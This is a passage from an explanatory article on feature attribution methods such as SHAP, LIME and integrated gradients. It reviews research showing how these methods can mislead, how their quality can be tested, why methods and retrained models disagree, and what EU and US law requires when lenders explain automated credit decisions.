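They then tested neural networks trained on five tables and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 inputs. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and checked whether one could tell from the attributions which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all tests. LIME and the plain gradient, which is the rate of change at the explained input, did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing.

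The test of direction was partly unfair to SHAP, because it treated a higher share as evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. Even in a linear model where risk rises with debt, everyone whose debt is below average gets a negative share. A careful reader would check whether the applicant's debt was above or below average, and might have done better than the experiment's rule. This objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every possible rule.

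### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define their question precisely and then answer it by running the model on suitable inputs. For a question about one feature, this takes little computation. To see how risk changes near the applicant's debt, an analyst can enter every debt from 10,000 to 30,000 euros in steps of 1,000, which takes 21 model calls. Doing the same for each of 100 features takes 2,100 calls, or about two seconds if each call takes a thousandth of a second. Permutation sampling, in the earlier example, needed 10 million calls to explain one applicant.

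The computation required rises quickly if the features may have to change together. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model responds to a watermark of ten pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues propose changing all ten pixels at random, many times, and concluding that the model is sensitive if the output ever rises. This test never gives a false positive, but it can miss a response that occurs only for a few combinations of pixel values.

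In their example, each pixel can change by up to 5%, the auditor looks for a change in output of at least 1%, and the output never changes by more than the largest change in any pixel. By their formula, each try has at least a 1 in 9,500 chance of finding the response, so a 90% chance of success takes about 22,000 tries, which they round to 20,000. With 20 pixels, it would take about 200 million tries. They also proved that no other way of querying the model can do much better in the worst case.

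Their formula seems too optimistic because it assumes that the combinations that trigger the response lie well inside the tested range. If the response is strongest when all ten pixels change by the full 5%, the range can contain as few as 1/1,024 of the combinations the formula assumes. The auditor would then need about 22 million tries. Most models are probably easier to test. If the output changes when the whole watermark disappears, one edited image is enough to show it.

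Like marginal attribution, direct queries may use off-distribution inputs. They also leave out any other changes in a person's circumstances that come with paying off a debt.

Bilodeau and colleagues are particularly concerned about medical uses. They cite Ruishan Liu and colleagues, who studied the eligibility criteria of cancer trials in 2021 and took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the survival results. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because it requires a continuous range and a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. But a Shapley value of zero can be misleading for yes-or-no features as well.

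### A decisive feature with a share of zero

Xuanxiang Huang and João Marques-Silva have published examples of this since 2023. One example, from *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026), has only two features and can be translated into a credit model. Applicants with a guarantor have a risk of 20%, whether or not they own a home. Without a guarantor, the risk is 10% for homeowners and 50% for everyone else. All four combinations are equally common. We want to explain the score of a homeowner with a guarantor.

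The average risk is 25%. It is 20% if we know only about the guarantor, 15% if we know only that the applicant owns a home, and 20% if we know both. Learning about the guarantor lowers the expected risk by 5 points if it comes first and raises it by 5 points if it comes second, so the guarantor's share is 0. Owning a home lowers the risk by 10 points if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, so its share is −5 points.

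The guarantor alone fixes this applicant's score at 20%, yet its attribution is zero. That zero does not mean "no influence", because without the guarantor the applicant's risk would be 10%. In Marques-Silva's original example, the output can be any number instead of a percentage, so one can make the second feature's attribution as large as one likes while the first feature's stays at zero.

Huang and Marques-Silva use a definition from logic to describe the problem. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the explained input's values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. In the example, the guarantor alone is sufficient, so it is relevant and owning a home is irrelevant.

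*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), co-written by Olivier Létoffé, gives a way to build models with yes-or-no outputs in which an irrelevant feature gets a positive share. A small example is a fraud filter that outputs 1 (flag the payment) if the account is new and exactly one of three checks fails, and 0 otherwise. Suppose all combinations are equally likely, and a payment from a new account passes all three checks, so the filter doesn't flag it. Passing all three checks guarantees this result whatever the account's age, so the age is irrelevant. But the exact shares are 0.172 for the new account and −0.120 for each check, so the irrelevant feature has the largest share in absolute size.

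To find out how common such cases are, they examined all 65,536 functions with four yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. Each function has 16 possible combinations of input values to explain, which makes about a million explanations in total. Marques-Silva reports the following counts, where "larger" means larger in absolute value.

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Cases per 100 combinations of function and input |
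|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a share other than zero | 99.67% | 74.5 |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger share than a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0 |
| A relevant feature has a share of zero | 11.90% | 4.1 |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest share of all | 1.90% | 0.2 |

The percentages in the middle column are high partly because a function counts if even one of its 16 inputs is problematic. Most of these functions are also arbitrary patterns that no one would train a model to learn, so the counts don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Similar examples exist for continuous and smooth models, so the problem is not limited to yes-or-no features.

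### Two notions of importance

One can object that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. In the fraud example, the shares of 0.172 and −0.120 correctly show that a new account makes a flag more likely and that passing the checks makes it less likely. They would mislead only someone who wanted to know whether the filter would have flagged the same payment from an older account.

Marques-Silva calls irrelevant features "absolutely unimportant", but one of his examples shows why others may disagree. A model outputs 1 if at least one of four features is 1. In the input being explained, only the fourth is 1, so only the fourth is relevant. If all inputs are equally likely, the exact shares are 0.23 for the fourth feature and −0.06 for each of the others. The others have negative shares because, while the fourth is unknown, learning that one of them is 0 makes an output of 1 less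 likely. Whether an explanation should include this depends on its purpose.

Marques-Silva himself notes that Shapley values follow from axioms and have "no immediate relationship" with relevance. His examples therefore refute a common interpretation of the shares, not the calculation itself. They still matter, because a loan applicant who reads that the guarantor's share is zero will probably conclude that the guarantor made no difference.

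### Repairing the value function

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) keep the Shapley formula and blame the value function, for which they and their colleagues have proposed two replacements.

In the first, v(S) is the probability that the model gives the same prediction as for the explained input, when only the features in S are known. This also solves a problem with classes that have numbers as names. In one of their examples, a decision tree sorts inputs into classes 0, 1, 4 and 7, and the only relevant feature gets a share of zero. Renaming classes 4 and 7 as 2 and 3 changes that share to 0.278, although the tree makes the same distinctions. The new value function depends only on whether two predictions are equal, so the names no longer matter. (Analysts can also avoid the problem by explaining the probability of one class.)

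However, the first repair doesn't help with yes-or-no outputs. The probability that the prediction stays the same is then either the expected output or one minus it, so the shares either don't change or only change sign.

The second repair sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S are sufficient and to 0 otherwise. A feature then gets a share of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The table shows both repairs for the two examples.

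| Feature | Original share | Same prediction | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a guarantor | 0 points | 0.5 | 1 |
| Owns a home | −5 points | 0 | 0 |
| New account | 0.172 | −0.172 | 0 |
| Each passed check | −0.120 | 0.120 | 1/3 |

The new shares measure something different from the old ones. Under the sufficiency rule, they are never negative and always add up to 1, so unlike the old shares, they can't show an applicant whether a feature raised or lowered the risk, or by how much.

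For numerical outputs, the analyst also has to decide how close two predictions must be to count as the same. In the credit example, suppose the analyst ignores differences of up to 15 percentage points. Owning a home is then sufficient too, because a homeowner's risk is either 10% or 20%. Both features now get a share of 1/2, although the model and the applicant have not changed.

Checking whether a set of features is sufficient is fast for a single decision tree, but can be very slow for a large neural network. *The Explanation Game* (2025), by the same three researchers, therefore introduced nuSHAP, a program that checks only a sample of inputs. It counts a set of features as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the explained input on those features also gets the same prediction. It then estimates the shares by random sampling, as other Shapley methods do.

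Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the shap package on ten tables and a set of handwritten digits. They scored the agreement between the two feature rankings from 0 to 1, with most of the weight on the top three features. When they ranked shap's values by absolute size, the average agreement was 0.84 on the smallest table, a set of flower measurements, but below 0.5 on seven of the other tables and 0 on the digits. Their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools is too strong for the smaller tables.

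Marques-Silva takes the low agreement as evidence that shap's results are of very poor quality. This conclusion assumes relevance is the right standard. The comparison shows that the choice of value function often changes which features appear most important, but it can't show which choice is right for a particular user.

On the tables, nuSHAP took between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds per explanation, while shap took up to 28. On the digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds and shap took 281. However, nuSHAP reused the inputs that shap had already generated, so its times may leave out much of the work of running the model.

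Marques-Silva describes nuSHAP as a prototype, and its results depend heavily on the sample. If the sample is the bank's own records, exact matches become scarce, as they do in conditional attribution. Any feature whose value no one else shares then counts as sufficient on its own. If all 40 features do, each gets a share of 1/40 and the explanation is useless. Marques-Silva notes that the underlying method can use conditions other than exact equality, such as ranges, which should reduce this problem.

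The comparison with shap avoided it by using the artificial rows that shap creates, which copy the applicant's known values. But many of these rows may be off-distribution, and a set of features counts as insufficient if even one unrealistic row gets a different prediction.

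## Testing an attribution and handling disagreement

The comparison between nuSHAP and the shap package could not show which program was right, and almost every test of an attribution has the same problem. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) points out that real tables come with no correct attribution to compare against, and that the usual substitutes are circular. Two methods that agree may share a mistake, and the model may not work the way an expert expects even when the expert finds the explanation plausible.

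For a fixed model and value function, the Shapley values are uniquely determined, and the MSE_v score can compare estimates of the conditional value function. But data cannot determine which value function to use, because that depends on what the reader wants to know. Researchers have therefore developed indirect tests, each of which detects only certain kinds of error.

### Repeating the calculation

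The simplest test is to explain the same prediction again with a new random sample. Suppose debt gets 5.0 points and missed payments get 4.6, and the difference varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 21% of runs will put missed payments first. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.16, and fewer than 1% of such averages will put missed payments first.

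Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, tested how stable feature rankings were for a neural network trained on breast cancer data with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. They ran Kernel SHAP 20 times on the same network, each time using a different 50 rows of data to fill in the removed features, and ranked the features by their average absolute share. They called a pair unstable if its order reversed more than 10% of the time. With 50 rows, 11% of pairs were unstable, and with 200 rows, 4% were. When they trained 20 networks that differed only in their random starting point, 87% of pairs were unstable, so repeating only the sampling would have missed most of the variation.

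Methods without any random step, such as the path-dependent variant of Tree SHAP, always pass this test, even when their shares are biased.

### Deleting the top features

Deletion tests check whether the features with the largest shares affect the output. The analyst removes features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records how quickly the output falls. A good ranking should make the output fall faster than a random order does. Wojciech Samek and colleagues developed this test for images in 2017, under the name pixel flipping, and found that layer-wise relevance propagation ranked pixels better than two older methods. The LendingClub experiment described earlier, in which predicted risk fell faster under the marginal ranking, was also a deletion test.

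The test needs its own rule for removing a feature, and the result depends on that rule. In the income model, setting the applicant's income to the average lowers the score from 1 to 0. If the analyst instead draws incomes typical of people with the same rent, the score falls only to 0.8. A test that replaces features with their averages therefore tends to favour attributions that do the same, as it did for the linear LendingClub model. The output may also fall because the altered input is off-distribution rather than because the deleted feature was important.

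### Retraining after removal

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a solution to this last problem in 2019, called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Compute attributions for all the training data.
2. Replace the highest-ranked features, say the top 10%, with an uninformative value in both the training and the test data.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered data.
4. Measure how much accuracy it loses, and repeat with larger percentages.

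The new model was trained on altered inputs, so they are no longer unusual. In tests on image classifiers, Hooker and colleagues found that many popular attribution methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. Only certain methods that average over many noisy copies of an image did better.

This result became harder to interpret in 2022, when Yao Rong and colleagues showed that the shape of the removed area can reveal the image's class. If a method correctly marks all the pixels of a bird, the retrained network can still recognize the bird from the shape of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the method appears to have failed.

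Correlated columns cause a similar problem in tabular data. Suppose an outcome depends only on income, and a model uses only income. A correct marginal attribution ranks income first. If the analyst removes income and retrains, the new model will use rent instead. If rent and income have a correlation of 0.8, a linear model can still recover 64% of the variation in income from rent. The loss of accuracy depends on the information left in the data, so it is weak evidence about the original model.

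Katakam applied ROAR to a US census dataset of 45,222 people and a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers. Removing the top 5% to 10% of the census features increased accuracy from 81.5% to about 82% for four of the five methods, probably because other columns contained the same information. Averaged over removals of up to half the features, the five methods' accuracies ranged from 78.8% to 80.1% on the census data and from 74.9% to 76.7% on the credit data. Katakam concludes that the methods identify comparably important features. But the experiment did not include a random ranking, so the accuracies could also be similar because none of the methods is much better than chance. ROAR also averages the attributions over all rows before it ranks the features, so a good result doesn't show that the explanation given to any one person is right.

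### Randomizing the model

An attribution should change if the model changes completely. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing the trained weights of image networks with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The plain gradient changed, but some methods, such as guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same picture for a random network as for a trained one. These pictures looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, which a method can find without using anything the network has learned.

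Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of these failures came from the choice of tasks. If the relevant object is also the most prominent one in the picture, attributions for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. A failure on one set of images therefore justifies investigating a method further, but not rejecting it.

Passing is even weaker evidence, because it requires only that the attribution depend on the weights. A method that gave each pixel a number copied from an arbitrary weight in the network would pass. Shapley methods that run the model on each coalition will nearly always pass too. The test is more useful for networks that output attributions directly, such as FastSHAP, because it would detect an explainer that nobody retrained after replacing the model.

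### Artificial data with known answers

Researchers who generate their own data know which features matter. Katakam used such data to compare five methods, including a new one called AGOP-IxG. It starts from the gradient at the input being explained. It then uses the gradients of all the training rows to find the directions in which the model usually responds, and suppresses the others. Finally, it multiplies the result by each feature's distance from its average.

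Katakam trained a neural network on each of three tasks, all with 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. In the linear task, the class depended on weighted sums of five features. In the sparse task, it depended on curved functions and products of five features, and in the interaction task, mostly on products of pairs among six features. The remaining features were noise. Katakam then compared the attributions with the rule that generated the classes. The table shows the average rank correlation with the correct attribution, where 1 is a perfect match, followed by the percentage of the truly most important features that the method ranked at the top.

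| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707, 89.5% | 0.516, 51.4% | 0.534, 52.1% |
| LIME | 0.696, 91.5% | 0.358, 42.3% | 0.230, 36.7% |
| SHAP | 0.642, 80.1% | 0.511, 51.5% | 0.466, 47.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559, 68.5% | 0.403, 44.1% | 0.432, 46.3% |
| Input times gradient | 0.521, 64.3% | 0.400, 44.0% | 0.431, 46.7% |

No method was best on every measure. LIME found the most top features in the linear task but came last in the other two, which makes sense because it fits a linear model. AGOP-IxG had the highest rank correlation in all three tasks and assigned the least attribution to noise features. But under ROAR, it came last on the census data and third on the credit data.

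The benchmark probably favours AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method. The same features are noise in every row, so a method that learns from the whole dataset which features to suppress has an advantage. For the nonlinear tasks, Katakam also defines the correct attribution as the feature's value times the slope of the generating rule, a formula much closer to AGOP-IxG than to SHAP. For example, one of the class scores includes the square of a standardized feature. In a row where this feature is 1, the benchmark's correct attribution is 2 before rescaling (the value 1 times the slope 2). But the square is 1 both in this row and on average, so the feature's exact Shapley share is 0, and SHAP would lose points even if it made no error.

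A more general problem is that the correct answers describe the data, not the trained network. Katakam reports that the network classified every training row correctly but only about 85% of new rows in the sparse task and 84% in the interaction task. Random noise had changed some of the training labels, so the network must have memorized those labels, possibly by using the noise features. An attribution that gives those features some credit could then describe the network accurately.

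An analyst can avoid this problem by choosing the model instead of the data. If we replace the bank's model with the formula "score equals income" and keep the real applicants, marginal attribution must give every feature except income a value of zero. This checks the software and its settings, but it can't show how large the estimation error will be for a more complicated model.

### Two methods, one model

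Since none of these tests identifies a single best method, analysts often try several and get conflicting attributions. The conflict can come from the method, the rule for removing features or the model itself, and the right response depends on the source.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues applied methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients to the same trained models and found that the explanations often disagreed. The data scientists they asked had no reliable way to resolve such conflicts and often relied on rules of thumb.

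Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. In model C from the earlier debt example, SHAP attributes +5 points to the applicant's debt, while the gradient is −1 point per thousand euros. Averaging the two or taking a vote between them would give a number with no clear meaning. It is better to decide first whether the applicant wants to know how their debt compares with other people's or what a small change in debt would do.

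### Two removal rules, one model

Methods with the same name can also disagree because they fill in missing features differently. Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, tested this on a model that predicts house prices in King County, Washington. Marginal attribution gave a $97,000 reduction in one house's predicted price due to its floor space of 1,360 square feet, while conditional attribution gave a $316,000 reduction. A likely reason is that floor space is correlated with other features, such as construction quality.

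To compare the rules over many houses, Xu and colleagues took 500 random pairs and divided the difference between the two houses' shares for size by the difference in their floor space. This gives a price per square foot that doesn't depend on each method's starting value.

| How the method fills in removed features | Average dollars per square foot |
|---|---|
| Zeros | 95 |
| Average values | 149 |
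| Tree SHAP | 158 |
| Values spread evenly over each feature's range | 170 |
| Marginal, all training data | 172 |
| Conditional | 234 |
| Marginal, training data summarized by clusters | 260 |

Shortening the calculation can change an attribution substantially. The two marginal rows are supposed to apply the same rule, but replacing the training data with a small set of typical houses raised the figure by half. That changed it more than switching from marginal to conditional attribution did.

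Xu and colleagues propose comparing each house with one similar house that has been sold. This is baseline attribution with a real reference input. In their example, the house is 430 square feet smaller than the comparison house, which lowers its predicted price by $27,000. It also has less traffic noise, which raises the prediction by $38,000. These numbers are easy to understand because the reader can see both houses. The calculation took 0.08 seconds, compared with 1.83 seconds for marginal attribution over all the training data.

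The pairwise method passes several of the tests in its favour by definition. One test involved changing only the floor space of 500 houses and checking whether the share for floor space changed by as much as the prediction. The pairwise method had to match perfectly because the two inputs differed only in floor space and the shares must add up to the difference in prediction. Conditional attribution spread the change over several features, as it is designed to do. A single explanation also depends on the choice of comparison house, and unusual houses may have no good match.

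### Two models, one prediction

Different models can also reach the same decision for different reasons. In the March 2026 preprint *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana trained three versions of gradient-boosted trees, a random forest and a logistic regression on 24 datasets. The study used only cases that all five models put in the same class, about 68% of the test data, and compared the SHAP rankings of every pair of models on each case, making 93,510 comparisons in total.

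In 35.4% of these comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The average was 0.68 between two tree models but 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression. In a follow-up on 20 of the datasets, 76.8% of pairs differed in at least one of their top three features, which are the ones people are most likely to read.

For 200 people in the census data who received the same income prediction from both models, the features with the largest attributions were mostly marital status, relationship and occupation for the boosted trees, and education, sex and age for the logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would suspect only the logistic regression, although both models made the same predictions for these people.

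The study matched models on their decisions, not their accuracy, although its result is often summarized as equally accurate models disagreeing on their explanations. The logistic regression was right in 79% of cases on average and the tree models in 82% to 83%. The study also counted two models as agreeing if one gave a probability of 51% and the other 99%. SHAP usually explains the score, so part of the disagreement may reflect different scores. Two models that return the same score for every possible input have identical exact Shapley values under the same removal rule, whatever their type.

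Thackshanaramana also changed the explanation method along with the model, using Tree SHAP for the tree models and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression. As the house prices show, such a change can alter the shares even for a single model. A check that used LIME for all models on five datasets found a gap of 0.08 between the two kinds of pair, compared with 0.26 with SHAP. LIME's linear approximation may hide some real differences, so the true effect of the model type could lie between these figures.

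Thackshanaramana considers a second experiment the most important. It trained all models on the same data and compared boosted trees trained with different random seeds. Their rankings agreed perfectly, whereas boosted trees and logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.37. But the experiment probably compared each boosted-tree model with an exact copy of itself. Caraker and colleagues point out that the seed has no effect in XGBoost, the software used, unless the user turns on random sampling of rows or columns, and Thackshanaramana reports using default settings, which do no such sampling. The perfect agreement therefore probably doesn't show that retraining has no effect or that the type of model explains all the disagreement. In another part of the study, neural networks had an average correlation of 0.55 with each other and 0.51 with tree models, so for them the type of model made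 little difference.

The preprint has one author, and its title page names no journal or conference, so it has probably not passed peer review. I think it shows that the same decision can have very different explanations, but not how much of the difference is due to the type of model.

It also offers a practical measure, the average rank correlation between all pairs of models for one case. A fifth model agreed with the first four 89% of the time when their average was above 0.7, but only 34% of the time when it was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana warns that these thresholds come from the same datasets as the test and may not carry over to others.

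### When retraining reverses the order

In a May 2026 preprint, Caraker and colleagues argue that disagreement between retrained models is sometimes unavoidable. They consider rankings of features by overall importance, measured, for example, by the average absolute share across a dataset, and define three properties that one might want.

- Faithful: if a model gives income a larger attribution than rent, the ranking for that model puts income above rent.
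- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

Suppose income and rent are so closely related that a model can predict default equally well from either. One training run may then produce a model that relies more on income, and another run a model that relies more on rent. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. Either order is unfaithful to one of the models, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once.

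This proof is correct, and Caraker and colleagues checked it with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. It is very short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. If two models rank the features differently, no single ranking can match both. The proof's practical importance depends on how often this happens.

In the breast cancer data, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped order in the importance ranking in 48% of comparisons between retrained tree models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but swapped order only 2% of the time, because one feature was clearly more important. High correlation alone therefore doesn't make a ranking unstable, since the features must also be about equally important. In a set of 32,581 loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86,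 but age contributed three times as much and their order never changed.

Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 tree models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features reversed its order in more than 10% of the models. One such pair is enough to count a dataset as unstable, so the result doesn't mean that 68% of rankings are unreliable. A simulation of lending decisions is closer to what an applicant would experience. It used five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and three other features. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which of 25 retrained models the lender used.

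### Averaging and reporting ties

The proposed remedy is to give up completeness:

1. Train several models with the same procedure and different random seeds. Caraker and colleagues recommend at least 25 if a first test with five finds unstable pairs.
2. Average each feature's importance over the models.
3. For each pair of correlated features, divide the average difference in importance by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the difference divided by the square root of the number of models.
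4. If the result is less than 1.96 in absolute value, report the two features as tied.

For example, suppose income's importance minus rent's is 0.3, −0.2, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.1 in five models. The average is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.114. Their ratio is 0.88, which is below the recommended test's threshold of 1.96, so the features are tied. The usual statistical threshold for five models is higher, about 2.8, so the recommended test will sometimes report an order that the evidence doesn't support. A tie may only mean that there were too few models to detect a real difference.

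The number of models needed depends on the ratio of the average difference to its variation between models. For an average to have the right order 95% of the time, the number of models must be about 2.71 divided by the square of this ratio. A ratio of 0.5 requires 11 models. For the two measurements of tumour size, the ratio is about 0.15, which requires 120 models.

Caraker and colleagues report that reversals for this pair fell from 45% with single models to 30% with averages of 25 and to zero with averages of 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because they had trained only 50 models and so had only one average of 50, with no other to compare it with. By their formula, averages of 50 new models would still have the wrong order about 14% of the time. The claim that averaging made every rejected applicant's main reason stable has the same weakness, since the simulation had only 25 models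 to average.

A more important limitation is that averaging explains the training procedure rather than a particular model. If the bank's deployed model uses income and ignores rent, a report that the two are tied is wrong about that model, even if it is right about the training procedure. Caraker and colleagues accept this and recommend reporting the single model's attributions with a warning when someone needs to understand that model. But they also call a discrimination audit based on one model "a coin flip". That applies when an auditor is judging the training procedure, but two auditors who examine the same deployed model with the same method should get the same answer, apart from sampling error.

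They also argue that conditional attribution doesn't solve the problem when the features have equal effects. Their experiment doesn't test this, as they acknowledge, because it used the shap package's "interventional" mode, which computes marginal attributions. The earlier example suggests that conditioning reduces the size of the disagreement but doesn't prevent the order from changing. If retraining replaced a model that uses only income with one that uses only rent, our applicant's marginal shares for income and rent would change from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, but the conditional shares would change only from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6. The order still reverses, but the gap between the conditional shares shrinks as the correlation approaches 1, so a reader can see that the order hardly matters.

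Like the March preprint, this one lists no journal or conference on its title page, and its authors describe themselves as independent researchers. Lean confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it can't check the experiments or whether the assumptions describe real models. For instance, one formula predicts that when a group of features has a correlation of 0.95, boosted trees use the dominant feature about ten times as often as the others. In the experiments, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.6.

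### A sequence of checks

An analyst can put these tests in order of cost, starting with those that need only the existing model.

| Check | How a failure shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the shares | The total differs from the prediction minus the average | The software explains another scale, such as log-odds, or the estimate is noisy |
| Replace the model with a simple formula and keep the data | The shares differ from the known answer | The software uses another removal rule, or estimates the distribution badly |
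| Repeat with new random samples | The main features change places | Too few coalitions or too few rows of data |
| Change a top feature and run the model again | The output hardly moves, or moves in an unexpected direction | The share reflects distant inputs, or another feature duplicates this one |
| Use a second removal rule or reference group | The order or the signs change | Features depend on one another, or the groups differ |
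| Explain a model trained on shuffled outcomes | The shares look much the same as before | The explainer doesn't respond to the model |
| Train at least five more models in the same way | Correlated features change places | The data don't determine which feature a model will use |

The analyst should correct the calculation before anyone uses the explanation if the total is wrong, the shares for the simple formula are wrong, repeated runs disagree, or the explainer gives similar shares for a model trained on shuffled outcomes. But if the order of the features changes only with the removal rule or after retraining, the calculation may be correct, and a larger sample won't help. The analyst should state which model and removal rule the shares describe. If editing a top feature doesn't have the expected effect, its share may still be a correct comparison with other applicants, but nobody should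 present it as advice on what to change.

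## Using attributions to explain a deployed model

An attribution can pass every check and still mislead its reader. In 2020, Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people in about thirty organizations. Most of the explanations they heard about went to engineers for debugging models, and few reached the people affected by the models' decisions.

Specialists misread attributions too. Also in 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using SHAP charts and a more readable type of model, and surveyed 197. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

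Recent studies suggest that attribution methods are widely used but often don't satisfy their users. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts who work with text models. SHAP and LIME were popular for tasks ranging from detecting hate speech to matching CVs with jobs, but only four experts said that their methods met their goals.

*Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) reports that experts who received written explanations of recommended process settings skipped the detailed attributions and looked for the recommendation. One reviewer, who had no background in SHAP, found the section on what the values meant unclear. The developers then removed the raw values, rounded the other numbers and put a one-sentence recommendation first. These changes make an explanation easier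 to use, but a reader who never sees the attributions depends entirely on whoever summarises them.

Readers' opinions don't show whether an explanation is right. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), 37 practitioners judged whether attributions for code-writing tasks matched their own understanding and could support their decisions. An attribution that confirms a mistaken belief would score well on the first question.

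Even a correct chart is easy to misread. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), used SHAP charts of a refused credit application. The chart for "good credit" starts at the average score of 0.7 and ends at 0.32, and the chart for "bad credit" starts at 0.3 and ends at 0.68. Both describe the same decision, but each feature's attribution has the opposite sign in the second chart, so a reader who overlooks the label would mistake reasons against the applicant for reasons in their favour.

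### What European law requires

In the case behind a major European ruling on automated credit decisions, a phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet Austria told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court, the score the company disclosed to her indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

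In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in case C-203/22 on what a company must tell a customer about an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

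The ruling names no attribution method. It suggests that a company could tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A list of Shapley values doesn't provide this information, but rerunning the model with changed data does. The requirement to describe what the company actually did also counts against conditional attribution here, because if the explanation credited rent, a customer would reasonably conclude that the model had used her rent.

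The EU's AI Act adds a second right, set out in *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk). People can demand an explanation from an organization that uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

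This right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. It will therefore probably matter most when a loan officer uses a score to help make the final decision, because the GDPR right in the Austrian case covers decisions based solely on automated processing. An attribution would then be only part of the explanation, since it explains the score but not how the loan officer used it. The European consumer organization BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Article 86 doesn't state this, and neither it nor the court's ruling specifies a method.

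Article 13 of the Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to make each system transparent enough for the organizations that use it to interpret its output, and to provide instructions for use. It doesn't prescribe an explanation method either.

In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including the one in Article 13. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so a lender would need to check its starting date separately.

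### What US lenders must tell applicants

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons in an adverse-action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explained in two circulars, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* and *Circular 2023-03*, how this requirement applies to complex models. In the second, it said that lenders may choose reasons from a sample form only if those reasons are specific and are the principal ones. In a statement about that circular, the CFPB added that lenders must give specific reasons even if an algorithm makes them hard to identify.

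CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation but didn't change the Act or Regulation B, which implements it, so lenders must still give specific reasons. The official commentary to Regulation B, which the trade association CDIA quotes, also requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons, even if applicants may not see how a factor relates to creditworthiness. A lender therefore can't replace a strange reason with a more plausible one.

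The same commentary comes closer than the European rules to specifying a method. For credit scores, it describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. The reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored.

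When a score is a sum of separate points for each factor, the first comparison is marginal attribution with all applicants as the reference group, and the second uses borderline approvals instead. A model in which features interact has no separate points for each factor, but Shapley values can supply them. Conditional attribution fits these rules badly because it can select a factor that the system never scored.

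### What financial supervisors expect

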